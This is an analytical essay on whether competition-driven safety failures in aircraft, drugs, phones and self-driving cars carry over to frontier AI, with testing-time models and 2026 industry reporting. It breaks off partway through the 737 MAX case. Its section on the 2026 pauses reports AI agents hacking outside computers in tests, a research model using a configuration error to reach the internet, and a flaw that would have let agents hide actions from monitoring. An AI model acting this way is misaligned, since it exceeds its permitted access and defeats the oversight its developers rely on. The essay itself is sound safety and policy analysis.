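# Competition-Driven Safety Failures in Other Industries and Whether They Transfer to Frontier AI

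## How a race between firms can cause a safety failure

Competition between firms on price, quality and speed usually benefits customers, but it can make products less safe. Testing takes time and money, buyers often cannot tell how much a maker did, and a firm that tests for longer than its rivals may reach the market after them. Makers of aircraft, drugs, phones and self-driving cars have all hurt people with products they rushed out while a competitor was close. Many researchers now worry that the same will happen in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that train them. Writing on AI safety often cites the older industries as a warning. How useful the comparison is depends on what it means to say that competition caused a failure, and on how anyone could know that it did.

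### What counts as competition-driven

A competition-driven safety failure occurs when a product causes harm and its maker would have built or released it more carefully without pressure from competitors.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, describes how competition can push companies to cut safety work. Suppose several companies are building a similar system, and each values first place above second and second above third. If one company moves staff and money from testing to speed, it improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. If they all do it, they finish in roughly the order they would have anyway, but with riskier products. All of them would have preferred that nobody cut testing. A price war has the same structure and is mostly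 good for the public, but some of the harm from safety cuts falls on people who never bought the product.

The argument depends on being first having value, and Askell and colleagues admit that it may not. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. A company far ahead of its competitors also has less reason to trade safety for speed. So the argument applies when several firms are close together and arriving early brings at least a moderate reward.

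Many products hurt people for reasons unrelated to competition. An engineer who miscalculates a load might have made the same mistake on any schedule. Fraud is also a separate category, though it can overlap with competition-driven failure. Volkswagen committed fraud when it cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, but that fraud was competition-driven only if the company would have been honest without rivals.

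Thrift is harder to attribute to competition, because a monopolist also saves money by testing less when customers cannot see the difference. Askell and colleagues think that a company able to shut out future competitors would feel less market pressure to be careful, which suggests that competition sometimes improves safety. Organizations can also rush without a rival. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised against launching *Challenger* in freezing weather. NASA managers pushed back until Thiokol's management gave way, and seven people died. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, attributes the hurry to NASA's need to justify the money it had spent on the shuttle.

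The same ambiguity affects AI companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) distinguishes the race for market dominance from a loss-making start-up's need to survive, and argues that the second compounds the first. Lack of cash has since become a poor explanation for the behavior of at least one AI company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary on the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares, reports that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But Anthropic had also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes however its business performs. A firm with that obligation would want to sell its products early even if it had no competitors.

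### Showing that a rival was the cause

Evidence that competition caused a safety failure is always indirect, because nobody can rerun a launch without the rival. Launch timing is the weakest kind. Firms in one industry often launch at similar times anyway, so a product that comes out just ahead of a competitor's can look rushed when it wasn't. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced new models within about a day of each other. According to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026), OpenAI had delayed parts of its model, Astra, by several weeks to build and test stronger protections, though the dates alone would suggest a rush.

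Internal documents that name the rival are better evidence, because they record what the decision-makers were thinking. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3. This is good evidence that a competitor's release changed priorities inside OpenAI, but not that anyone shortened a safety test. To show that a race caused a safety failure, a document has to link the rival to the particular step that the firm skipped. Such documents tend to surface after a disaster, through lawsuits and official inquiries.

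Companies occasionally acknowledge that safety precautions can slow them down. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Because a prospectus lists everything that might go wrong, the warning is fair evidence that the company sees a trade-off but weak evidence of how it responds.

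The strongest evidence compares contested projects with uncontested ones, and biology provides a clean example. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, which scores every structure on objective measures of quality. They measured how attractive each target was by predicting its citations from facts a scientist would know before starting. More attractive targets drew more competing teams, who finished their structures sooner but at lower quality.

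Important proteins might simply be harder to solve, which could also produce that pattern. Hill and Stein therefore looked at federally funded teams that worked on the same kind of problem without the same race. These teams aim to cover a wide variety of structures and publish only about a fifth of theirs in journals. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall with importance just as steeply in their work, but it fell less steeply. In a separate survey, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared, and scientists who believed the competition was fierce worked faster and ran fewer quality checks.

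Frontier AI has no obvious comparison group, because only a handful of companies train the models and all of them face rivals. There is also no agreed measure of how safe a finished model is. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) propose a substitute. Researchers could code each revision to a company's published safety policy as stricter or looser and check what preceded it. Revisions should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, or competitive events if their standards are slipping under pressure. Barkett and colleagues leave this test to future work and acknowledge that the policy revisions and public resignations of safety researchers so far are consistent with either explanation.

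### How frontier models are made and sold, and who competes

Developers first collect and clean training data. In pre-training, they feed it to a model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with examples and feedback, testing it repeatedly until it meets their specification. They then connect it to other software, such as filters that block harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Safety testing includes measuring dangerous capabilities and red-teaming, in which testers try to get round the safeguards. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much of this testing stayed inside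 the companies. OpenAI uses its results to place a model in a capability tier, which determines the controls the company must have ready before it develops the model further or releases it.

A company's own staff can use a model before the public does, or instead of the public, and outsiders know especially little about this internal use. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. Companies often release models in steps. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, then opened it to everyone on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Most customers pay to use a model that stays on the company's servers, where the company can keep changing it. Developers of open-weight models instead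 publish the parameters and cannot recall the copies.

In late 2026 the main American competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, and Meta also releases its own models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish open weights, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models are on average only about four months behind closed ones. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old. Some of that must come from customers moving from one version of Claude to the next, but it suggests that new models bring in revenue and that a lead soon wears off. Launches continue, and *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in the second week of November.

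The people running these companies describe their competition as a race. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reviewed the product launches of early October and found nothing resembling a pause, although Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that his company was slowing work on the models after Astra where safety needed the time. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to move together. A firm caught in a collective action problem would take that position, but so might a firm with no intention of slowing down.

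### The cases and the transfer test

Six products from other industries supply most of the mechanisms.

| Product | Rival | What the maker hurried | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas DC-10 airliner | Lockheed TriStar | Design and repair of the cargo door | 346 deaths near Paris, 1974 |
| Merck's painkiller Vioxx | Celebrex | Approval and sales, before any trial designed to measure heart risk | Heart attacks and strokes; withdrawn 2004 |
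| Samsung Galaxy Note 7 phone | Apple iPhone 7 | Launch date and battery checks | Battery fires; withdrawn 2016 |
| Boeing 737 MAX airliner | Airbus A320neo | Reworking an old design in place of a new one | 346 deaths in two crashes, 2018–2019 |
| Uber's self-driving test cars | Waymo | Testing on public roads | Pedestrian killed in Arizona, 2018 |
| Cruise robotaxis | Waymo | Expansion of driverless service | Pedestrian dragged in San Francisco, 2023 |

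The two airliner death tolls are the same by coincidence. The evidence that competition with the named rival caused the failure is much stronger for some rows than for others.

Whether a mechanism behind one of these failures carries over to frontier AI comes down to three questions:

1. Is the mechanism's cause present among the companies that build frontier AI?
2. Is whatever checked it in the older industry present as well?
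3. Does AI add something that strengthens or weakens it?

A mechanism from another industry transfers to AI if its causes are present there and the checks on it are absent or weaker. Drug companies profit from being early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and buyers make a firm bear the cost of its failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the same explanation and finds those checks mostly missing in AI, where approval processes are minimal or nonexistent, liability law is underdeveloped and customers struggle to judge safety. As of 20 November 2026, California's plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors were still proposals, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Askell and colleagues add in a footnote that some unidentified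 factor may make such races unattractive in established industries, and that it may apply equally to AI. If so, the lack of regulation in AI matters less than it seems.

Answers to the third question can point either way. An AI company can alter a model on its own servers overnight, which no aircraft maker can do with a fleet, but it can't alter copies of open weights that others have downloaded. Barkett and colleagues note that an engineer can inspect a seal and measure its erosion, whereas the warning signs in an AI system are diffuse and hard to tell from normal behaviour. They also grant that people in AI are far more aware of their own risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They doubt that awareness is enough unless the organisations change, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

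### Cases chosen because they failed

The table includes only products that went wrong, and choosing cases by their outcome can suggest a causal link that a wider set of cases doesn't support. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example. Scholars had concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow, because the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had all kept tight control over labour while their economies grew rapidly. The political scientist Barbara Geddes scored labour repression from 1 to 4 across a much wider set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones. Across this wider set, repression accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Within East Asia alone, the same scores had accounted for 56 per cent. Growth there was unusually high,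 so choosing countries by region had amounted to choosing them by outcome.

The presence of a competitor in each of the six disasters does not show that competition causes disasters. Nearly every large manufacturer also had competitors during the many launches that harmed nobody. Two of the six disasters were in aviation, yet that industry has shown little sign of a race to the bottom in adopting AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that competition does not always reduce safety, and that its effects on testing, safety margins and timing have to be established in each setting.

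Arguments about AI often cite safety failures without comparing them with firms that faced the same pressure and did not fail. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Volkswagen and Boeing to show that corner-cutting firms can stay competitive, and then turns to AI companies. The two examples prove that a reckless firm need not be a weak one, but they don't show that pressure from competitors caused the recklessness, since the page includes no carmaker that faced the same pressure and did not cheat. Barkett and colleagues are more careful. They chose *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, and write that these cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure".

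Case studies are still useful. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, the political scientists David Collier and James Mahoney agreed that selection bias should worry people who study cases, even those with no wish to generalise, but added that disputes about it often arise from misunderstandings over which outcome a study is explaining and what it should be compared with. Here, a single well-investigated crash can show whether a race can lead a firm to overrule its own engineers, and by what steps. Estimating how likely that is also requires counting the hurried launches that went fine.

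The only available estimates for AI are expert opinions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 16.6 per cent chance that competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took additional measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues describe such figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The experts presumably based some of their beliefs on the same few famous disasters.

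## Launch timing and the cost of waiting

A firm with a nearly finished product has to decide how much longer to test it. Another month of testing will probably reveal more defects, but a competitor may launch in that month and take the customers. This preemption risk gives firms a reason to stop testing early. The strength of that reason depends mostly on how close the rival is to launching.

### When to stop testing

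Suppose that testing for $t$ months finds a share $Q(t)$ of a product's defects. Whoever launches first wins a prize worth $P\,Q(t)$, because customers pay more for a product that works, and a firm that comes second wins nothing. Rivals arrive at a steady rate of $k$ a month, so the chance that nobody else has launched by month $t$ is $e^{-kt}$. Money that comes later is also worth less, and a monthly discount rate $r$ shrinks the prize by a further factor of $e^{-rt}$. The expected value of launching after $t$ months is then

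$$V(t) = P\,Q(t)\,e^{-(r+k)t}.$$

Another month of testing raises $V$ by improving the product and lowers it by using up time. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best moment to stop:

$$\frac{Q'(t)}{Q(t)} = r + k.$$

The left side is the percentage rate at which further testing improves the product. It starts high and falls as the remaining defects get harder to find. The right side is the percentage of the expected prize that the firm loses by waiting. The size of the prize, $P$, drops out, so a bigger market shortens testing only if it attracts more rivals and so raises $k$.

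In an example with hypothetical numbers, $Q(t) = 1 - e^{-t/3}$, so each month of testing finds about 28 per cent of the remaining defects, and the discount rate is 1 per cent a month.

| Average wait for a rival | Months of testing | Defects found | Chance of launching first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 10.6 | 97% | 100% |
| 12 months ($k = 1/12$) | 4.6 | 78% | 68% |
| 2 months ($k = 1/2$) | 1.5 | 40% | 47% |

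A firm whose rival is two months from launch releases its product with 60 per cent of the defects unfixed, and it still loses the race more often than not.

A firm that launches after a rival usually still gets part of the prize, which makes the result less severe. If rivals keep launching and each launch removes only half of the remaining prize, the firm behaves as though $k$ were half as large. With $k = 1/2$ it would test for 2.5 months and find 56 per cent of the defects.

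All of this assumes that customers notice defects and pay less for products that have them. If they can't notice defects, the prize no longer depends on testing, and the firm does best to launch at once. The same problem arises when the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Suppose that releasing the product untested would do outsiders damage worth $h$ times the prize, and that the damage falls in proportion to the share of defects the firm finds. A firm that had to pay for the damage would replace $Q$ in its calculation with $Q - h(1-Q)$, and the share of defects it left in would fall by a factor of $1+h$. With $h = 1$ and a rival two months away, the firm would miss 30 per cent of the defects instead of 60, and test for 3.6 months. A firm that does not have to pay still tests for 1.5 months, however large $h$ is.

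The public also has much less reason than the firm to care about $k$, because the firm loses the prize if a rival wins the race, but customers can buy from the rival.

### Races to solve protein structures

If valuable projects attract more rivals, the most important work should also be the most rushed. Hill and Stein built a fuller version of this model for scientists, in which the runner-up gets some of the credit and nobody can see how far a competitor has got. They tested it on 20,434 protein structures in the public archive. To solve a structure, a scientist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and fits an atomic model to the resulting pattern. Taking more time improves the result at most of these steps, since a better crystal gives sharper data and more work on the atomic model gives a closer fit.

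Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's quality measures for each structure: how fine a detail the X-ray data can show, how well the finished model predicts the tenth or so of the data that the scientist set aside, and how many of the protein's bond angles are physically implausible. The archive's software calculates or checks these scores, so scientists can't inflate them.

Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were about 60 per cent more likely to end in a race between teams. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from X-ray to deposit, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Protein size strongly predicts how hard a protein is to solve, but controlling for it shrank the quality gap by only a tenth.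 Individual scientists also did worse work on their more promising projects than on their others, so the gap can't be entirely due to careless scientists choosing fashionable topics.

The best estimate of competition's effect comes from comparing federally funded teams, which care less about publishing first, with all the others. Quality declines less among the federally funded teams, and the difference is 0.4 standard deviations. The same comparison gives a time saving of more than four months. Hill and Stein consider the quality estimate conservative because the federally funded teams may also feel some rivalry.

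The study's most direct test provides weaker evidence. It measured whether another team turned out to be finishing the same protein, because Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition a scientist feared. Teams in such a race were about five months faster, but their structures were no worse, which Hill and Stein attribute to the noisy measure. When they instead used whether the protein was human, since human proteins matter more to medicine and draw more competitors, the loss of quality reappeared. Their survey also leaves doubt about how much competition reduces quality. Structural biologists who imagined a near-certain competitor planned to spend 11 months on a project, against 17 for those who imagined almost none, yet their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4 per cent lower. People may expect to save time mainly by working harder, and realise only later which checks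 they dropped.

Later teams solved many of the rushed protein structures again and closed about three quarters of the quality gap, though the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Improving a structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, so it costs about as much as solving it the first time. At $120,000 a structure, Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost $2.3 to $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 to $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions. They intend these figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

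They expect the same pattern wherever losing the race is costly and quality comes from steady effort. Where quality comes from lucky breakthroughs, a longer project does not necessarily produce a better product. Much software testing is steady work. Searching an AI model for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of yet may depend more on luck, so an extra month may help less than the formula suggests.

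### The Galaxy Note 7 and the iPhone

Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 launch is the usual example of a firm hurting its customers by rushing to beat a rival. Samsung unveiled the phone on 3 August 2016, ten days earlier in the year than its predecessor and about a month before Apple's expected iPhone launch. Within weeks, some batteries were catching fire. Samsung recalled 2.5 million phones, then discontinued the model when replacement phones also caught fire.

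The evidence that the iPhone influenced the Note 7's launch date comes almost entirely from a September 2016 Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed sources. As Fortune (2016) relayed it, Samsung's top executives saw an early Note 7, expected a dull iPhone that year, and moved the launch forward to take advantage. AppleInsider passed on a supplier's complaint that Samsung was unusually hard to work with and kept changing its mind about specifications. The phone's battery held 3,500 milliamp-hours, up from 3,000 in the previous Note. Android Authority and 9to5Mac's *Samsung’s exploding phones the result of a rush* repeated the story. All four outlets drew on the same anonymous interviews, so their accounts don't independently corroborate one another.

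If accurate, Bloomberg's report is good evidence that the iPhone influenced Samsung's launch date, but much weaker evidence that the date led to the fires. Samsung's own investigation, published in January 2017, attributed the fires to different manufacturing faults in its two suppliers' batteries. Nobody has identified a battery test that Samsung dropped to be ready by 3 August. Ten days is also a small change. In the illustration with a rival a year away, cutting ten days from the 4.6 months of testing lowers the share of defects found from 78 to 76 per cent. Pressure on suppliers throughout the project could have done far more damage than the change of date, but the complaints about that pressure come from the same unnamed people.

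In a Reuters story that Fortune (2016) carried that September, Samsung said it prepared its products extensively before release. Chang Sea-Jin, a business professor who had written a history of the company, said in the same story that it "feels like Samsung rushed a bit", though this was only an impression. The second supplier's fault reached customers in replacement phones that Samsung sent out within weeks of the recall, so haste to make up for the first failure may have mattered as much as haste to beat Apple.

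### Shorter tests at AI companies

The public evidence that AI companies have cut testing short comes mostly from people close to the tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, over the objections of some staff. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The company presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, which is suspicious but only weak evidence that competition influenced the date.

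The Financial Times went further in April 2025, reporting that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to assess its newest models, compared with the months testers had for GPT-4 two years earlier. Its sources, who had inside knowledge, blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing. One GPT-4 tester said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. The sources were again anonymous, and neither newspaper identified a harm that a longer test would have prevented.

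OpenAI answered in 2025 that automated tests had made assessment quicker. Faster tests can make a product safer even when the firm spends less time testing. In the illustration with a close rival, a firm that tested twice as fast would stop after about 1.3 months, sooner than before, but find 57 per cent of the defects instead of 40. To tell whether a model tested for less time is safer, outsiders would need to know what share of its problems the tests had found, and the companies themselves can only guess at that.

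Reporting in 2026 documents the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic in detail but not its effect on testing. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, OpenAI set its latest internal model to work on a famous unsolved mathematics problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. In June, three days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it was on a path towards AI that improves itself and that the world needed a way to slow down or pause. Less than a week later, OpenAI's leaders published a similar message on the day the company disclosed its own filing. Both companies were asking for a way to slow down while preparing to raise money on the strength of their rapid progress. No published document shows either company dropping a safety test to meet a release date or a share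 offering.

### Danger that reaches the firm itself

So far the harm has fallen on other people. Some of the people who build frontier AI think that it could kill them too. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. A firm that believes this has another reason to wait. If each extra month of testing multiplies the firm's own chance of survival by $e^{v}$, the stopping rule becomes

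$$\frac{Q'(t)}{Q(t)} + v = r + k.$$

Suppose $v$ is 0.08, so that a month's delay raises the chance of survival by about 8 per cent. A firm whose nearest rival is a year away would then test for 9.8 months, more than twice as long as before. A firm whose rival is two months away would test for 1.7 months instead of 1.5. Fear of a shared disaster therefore makes a firm with a comfortable lead test for much longer, but barely changes testing time when the race is close.

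Formal models of AI races differ over how much shared danger restrains competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that trade safety for speed on the way to a single breakthrough. The outcome is more dangerous when there are more teams, and when teams know more about how close the others are. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain in this model, which reverses the earlier finding about information. This is probably because a team racing to a single breakthrough is tempted to take more risks when it learns that a rival is close, whereas firms that must keep to an agreed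 pace over time need to see whether the others are doing so.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race among three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's odds of a commercial prize, but a disaster at any one of them destroys the value of all three. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, companies that race reach that second point in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. If all three followed the same speed rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent.

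In Gan's model, a company races for two reasons besides ordinary impatience. It wants the prize, and it counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between 75 and 4.1, or 69 per cent of the corresponding gap if the danger at full speed is only 25 per cent. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65 per cent in the more dangerous case and 44 per cent in the milder one.

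Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. The results are therefore not evidence that real companies are so strongly drawn to the prize. They do show that impatience and indifference to other people's risk would not be enough to make companies race that fast if they believed the danger was that great. Competition may be driving real companies, or they may believe the danger is much smaller and would hurry even without close rivals.

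Gan finds that when one company voluntarily slows to the speed that would be best for all three, the other two slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, which a simple account of racing would not predict. In August OpenAI called a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its models for release, as it later confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

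In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company fixed its defences, had teams of its own agents try to break out of them, repaired the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes moving training and testing into an offline environment. A day earlier, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had disclosed further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its production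 safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

The companies lost time to these pauses in a market where a lead doesn't last long, which shows that they will sometimes slow down despite the fear of being overtaken. But the pauses were short, each company decided for itself when to start again, and most of the restrictions covered training, so they are weak evidence of how long companies test finished models. Anthropic and OpenAI also both held back in August, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone.

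Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down in the same weeks. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, made proposals of increasing difficulty, which the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* sets out. Companies would first give independent evaluators permanent access, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. American companies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from the government, which might have to exempt them from antitrust law. Agreements with rival states would come last, starting with a ban on uses such as making biological weapons and moving on to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei thought a general slowdown or pause would be the hardest to secure. Altman said safety work had "significant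 costs" worth paying.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that the plan would let a few powerful companies from one country set the limits for everyone. President Trump suggested that the executives had ulterior motives. Hindustan Times reported a suspicion that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to delay going public. OpenAI did put off its share offering beyond 2026, saying it was continuing its safety work. It also shelved the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions are costly, but a company without a convincing story for investors might also have chosen to wait.

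On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and audits. It sets no penalties and, as Gan points out, no limit on how fast anyone develops. The accord therefore doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, because every company still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still make development safer at any given speed but, judging by the model, the effect would be modest. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe under racing would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent.

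Structural biologists once limited races without a formal agreement. Hill and Stein report that in the field's early days, a scientist who announced that she had crystallised a protein could expect others to let her solve its structure without competition. She could then take the extra time that would improve the result. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret. Frontier AI has fewer competitors, which should make such a custom easier to enforce, but far more money depends on the outcome.

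### How far the mechanism transfers

The incentive to stop testing early applies to frontier AI almost unchanged. Rivals release models within weeks or months of one another, and the companies earn much of their money from recent models, so $k$ in the stopping rule is high. Drug regulators require trial evidence regardless of competition, which sets a minimum testing time that AI companies do not have. How much competition lowers quality is much less certain. The best measurements come from protein science, where competition clearly lowered quality, though later work mostly repaired the loss. For AI, there are credible anonymous accounts that one company shortened its tests, but no public measurement of what longer tests would have found.

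Shared danger is the main restraint that AI adds, and the pauses of August and September suggest that it has some effect once something has visibly gone wrong. It restrains a firm least when rivals are close behind, as they usually are for the leading AI companies. A common minimum testing period would remove much of the reason to hurry, because no company would lose its place by waiting. By late November 2026, the leading companies had made no such agreement.

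## Design choices that are expensive to undo

Testing helps only if the firm can still act on the results. By the time a product is ready to test, its maker has usually bought tools, signed contracts and hired people for one design, and some faults can be fixed only by changing that design.

Suppose a firm is building design A and comes to suspect that design B would be safer. What it has already spent on A is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect the decision. What matters is the cost $R$ of finishing A, the cost $N$ of building B from the start, and the profit $D$ that the firm would lose by launching later. Switching pays only if

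$$\Delta L > N - R + D,$$

where $\Delta L$ is the reduction in accident losses that the firm itself would have to bear. As work on A goes on, $R$ falls towards zero, so the right side rises even if nobody learns anything new about safety. A perfectly rational firm will therefore accept a fault late in a project that would have changed its mind at the start. Managers who hate to write off past spending will hold on for longer still.

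A rival's launch raises $D$, because customers leave while the firm starts again, and it forces the firm to choose between A and B sooner. Without a rival, the firm can study both designs before it commits and may learn which is safer. Once a rival is taking orders, the firm loses customers every month it spends studying. Some are lost for decades, since an airline that buys one maker's aircraft trains its pilots and mechanics on them. The firm then tends to pick whatever it can promise soonest, which is usually a version of something it already makes.

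### The 737 MAX

The fullest official account of the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees he could see no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. He expected to build a new small aircraft for the end of the decade. That spring, according to the New York Times, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that the airline was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. American had bought only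 from Boeing for more than a decade. On 20 July it announced an order for 260 A320-family aircraft, 130 of them neos, and pledged to buy 100 re-engined 737s if Boeing went ahead with them. Boeing launched the 737 MAX on 30 August, with commitments for 496 aircraft from five customers.

The 737 MAX is some of the best evidence that a rival changed a design decision, because Boeing reversed its stated plan within seven months and the customer that prompted the reversal is known. Cost also mattered. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. On those figures, switching to a new aircraft would have cost Boeing an extra $7 billion at the start and the full $10 billion once it had finished the MAX, plus a delay in either case. Boeing was also losing money on every 787 it built. Yet it spent $60.5 billion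 on dividends and share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, so it could probably have paid for a new aircraft. It had less control over the schedule, and the MAX carried its first passengers in May 2017, some years before a new aircraft could have.

Boeing kept an airframe from the 1960s. The 737 sits low, which made it easy to load and service at small airports but meant the larger engines did not fit under the wing in the old position. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which made the aircraft less stable in certain flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

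Boeing also promised that pilots who flew the previous 737 would need no simulator training to fly the MAX. Simulator sessions are expensive for airlines, and the MAX's chief project engineer told investigators that avoiding them was a "design objective". In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new versions interchangeably. By July 2014 Boeing was publicly claiming that the MAX would need no simulator training, more than two years before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had decided whether to require it.

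Boeing made several later choices to protect that promise. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a synthetic airspeed indicator, already used on the 787, which computes airspeed as a check on the measured speed. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because the change might have led to simulator training. That June, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who acted on the regulator's behalf agreed.

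In March 2016 programme managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. However, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish that Boeing had coordinated the approval with the request. According to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the Department of Transportation's inspector general also faulted Boeing for not submitting documents about changes that made MCAS much stronger.

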